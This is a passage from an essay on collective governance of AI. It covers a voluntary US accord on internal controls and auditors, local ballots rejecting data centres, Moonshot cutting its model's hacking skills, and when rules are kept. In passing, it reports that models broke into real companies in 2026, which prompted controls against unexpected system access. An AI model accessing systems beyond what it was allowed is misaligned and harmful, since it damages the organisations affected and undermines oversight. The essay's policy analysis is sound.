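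Slow adoption therefore seems to give most workplaces some time, but it offers little protection where one fast adopter can harm everybody. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this, noting that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing damage. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that a gradual start is poor evidence about what comes later. Electricity took 40 years to change factories, but it couldn't help redesign them, as AI might.

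### Promises, laws and inspections

If people do have time, they can use it to make promises or laws, with or without a way to check that they are kept. A law without inspections can be weaker than it looks. *The Path of Most Resistance* notes that the treaty against biological weapons has limited means of enforcement, while the one against chemical weapons has its own inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the biological treaty and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stocks of chemical weapons had been destroyed, although Syria had used chemical weapons after joining that treaty.

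The main American agreement on AI is an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a reasonable response to models breaking into real companies that year.

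The auditors could let outsiders verify the promise, but the agreement sets no deadline for their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, and each company will only "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, so a company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps stricter rules. The threat of a law can make a voluntary promise more effective, but only while companies believe the threat is real.

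American voters have chosen a blunter method, voting against data centres. On 3 November 2026 they did so in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents were concerned about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Anyone can see whether a company has built a data centre, so a binding local ban needs few inspectors. But a town can only ban data centres within its borders. If a company builds 50 miles away instead, the residents keep their water but have no more say over AI than before. If enough towns refuse, computing power might become more expensive for everyone, which would slow AI down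 but not let people choose what it should do.

The Chinese company Moonshot limited its model's hacking skills without any agreement requiring it to. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The model seems to have stayed competitive, because in December it led a ranking of models with public weights, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Outsiders can test the model, but they have to rely on Moonshot's figure for what it would have scored otherwise. Because its weights are public, they can also train the missing skills back in.

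### When acting together works

The cases suggest, first, that collective direction requires enough people to agree that there is a harm worth preventing. Governments disagreed about CFCs for years, and the discovery in 1985 of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica added urgency to their talks. People who worry about AI don't agree on what to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a remedy for one danger can worsen another. If governments let only a few companies build powerful models, they may contain a dangerous machine more easily, but they also concentrate power in those companies.

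Once people have agreed on a rule, each party must have a reason to keep it. Suppose a party gains *g* by breaking the rule, has a probability *p* of getting caught, and then loses *L*. If it cares only about its own gains and losses, it will keep the rule when

*g* < *p* × *L*

The fine in the two-firm game had to meet the same condition. The ban on cloning has survived with few inspections because *g* is small for almost everyone. Air samples made *p* high for CFCs, while better substitutes reduced *g*. Nuclear weapons offer a very large *g*, so governments have had to make both *p* and *L* large. For encryption, *p* was close to zero once people could copy the software online.

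AI resembles each of these cases in some respects. Governments can find a large data centre about as easily as a reactor, but they can't easily find someone running a downloaded model at home. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has nothing like uranium for inspectors to track, and that determined rivals can match the leading models within months. Advanced chips may be a partial exception. Limiting them could slow the development of the most powerful models, even if it did little to stop older abilities from spreading.

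How much restraint harms a party depends on what it loses by falling behind. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* sets out the same objection that Anthropic raised, that a slowdown would mostly hold back careful developers. This is a serious problem for voluntary measures such as the accord, which does not cover Moonshot or any other Chinese company. But falling behind may do less harm than the objection assumes. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* observes that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas a country two years behind in AI has slightly worse AI. The essay makes an exception for AI that improves itself so fast that the first to build it can't be caught. Lawfare makes the related point that a race in AI, unlike a race to the Moon, has no finish, because new abilities soon spread to rivals. This spread reduces the reward for winning but also makes any restriction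 on those abilities harder to maintain.

Finally, people need to be able to reverse their decisions, because then they don't have to know all the effects in advance. The difficulty of predicting those effects is the part of Collingridge's dilemma they can do least about. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models partly because such models keep power from concentrating in a few hands, which is a real benefit. But a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so offering the model only through its own service at first leaves it free to decide later whether to publish.
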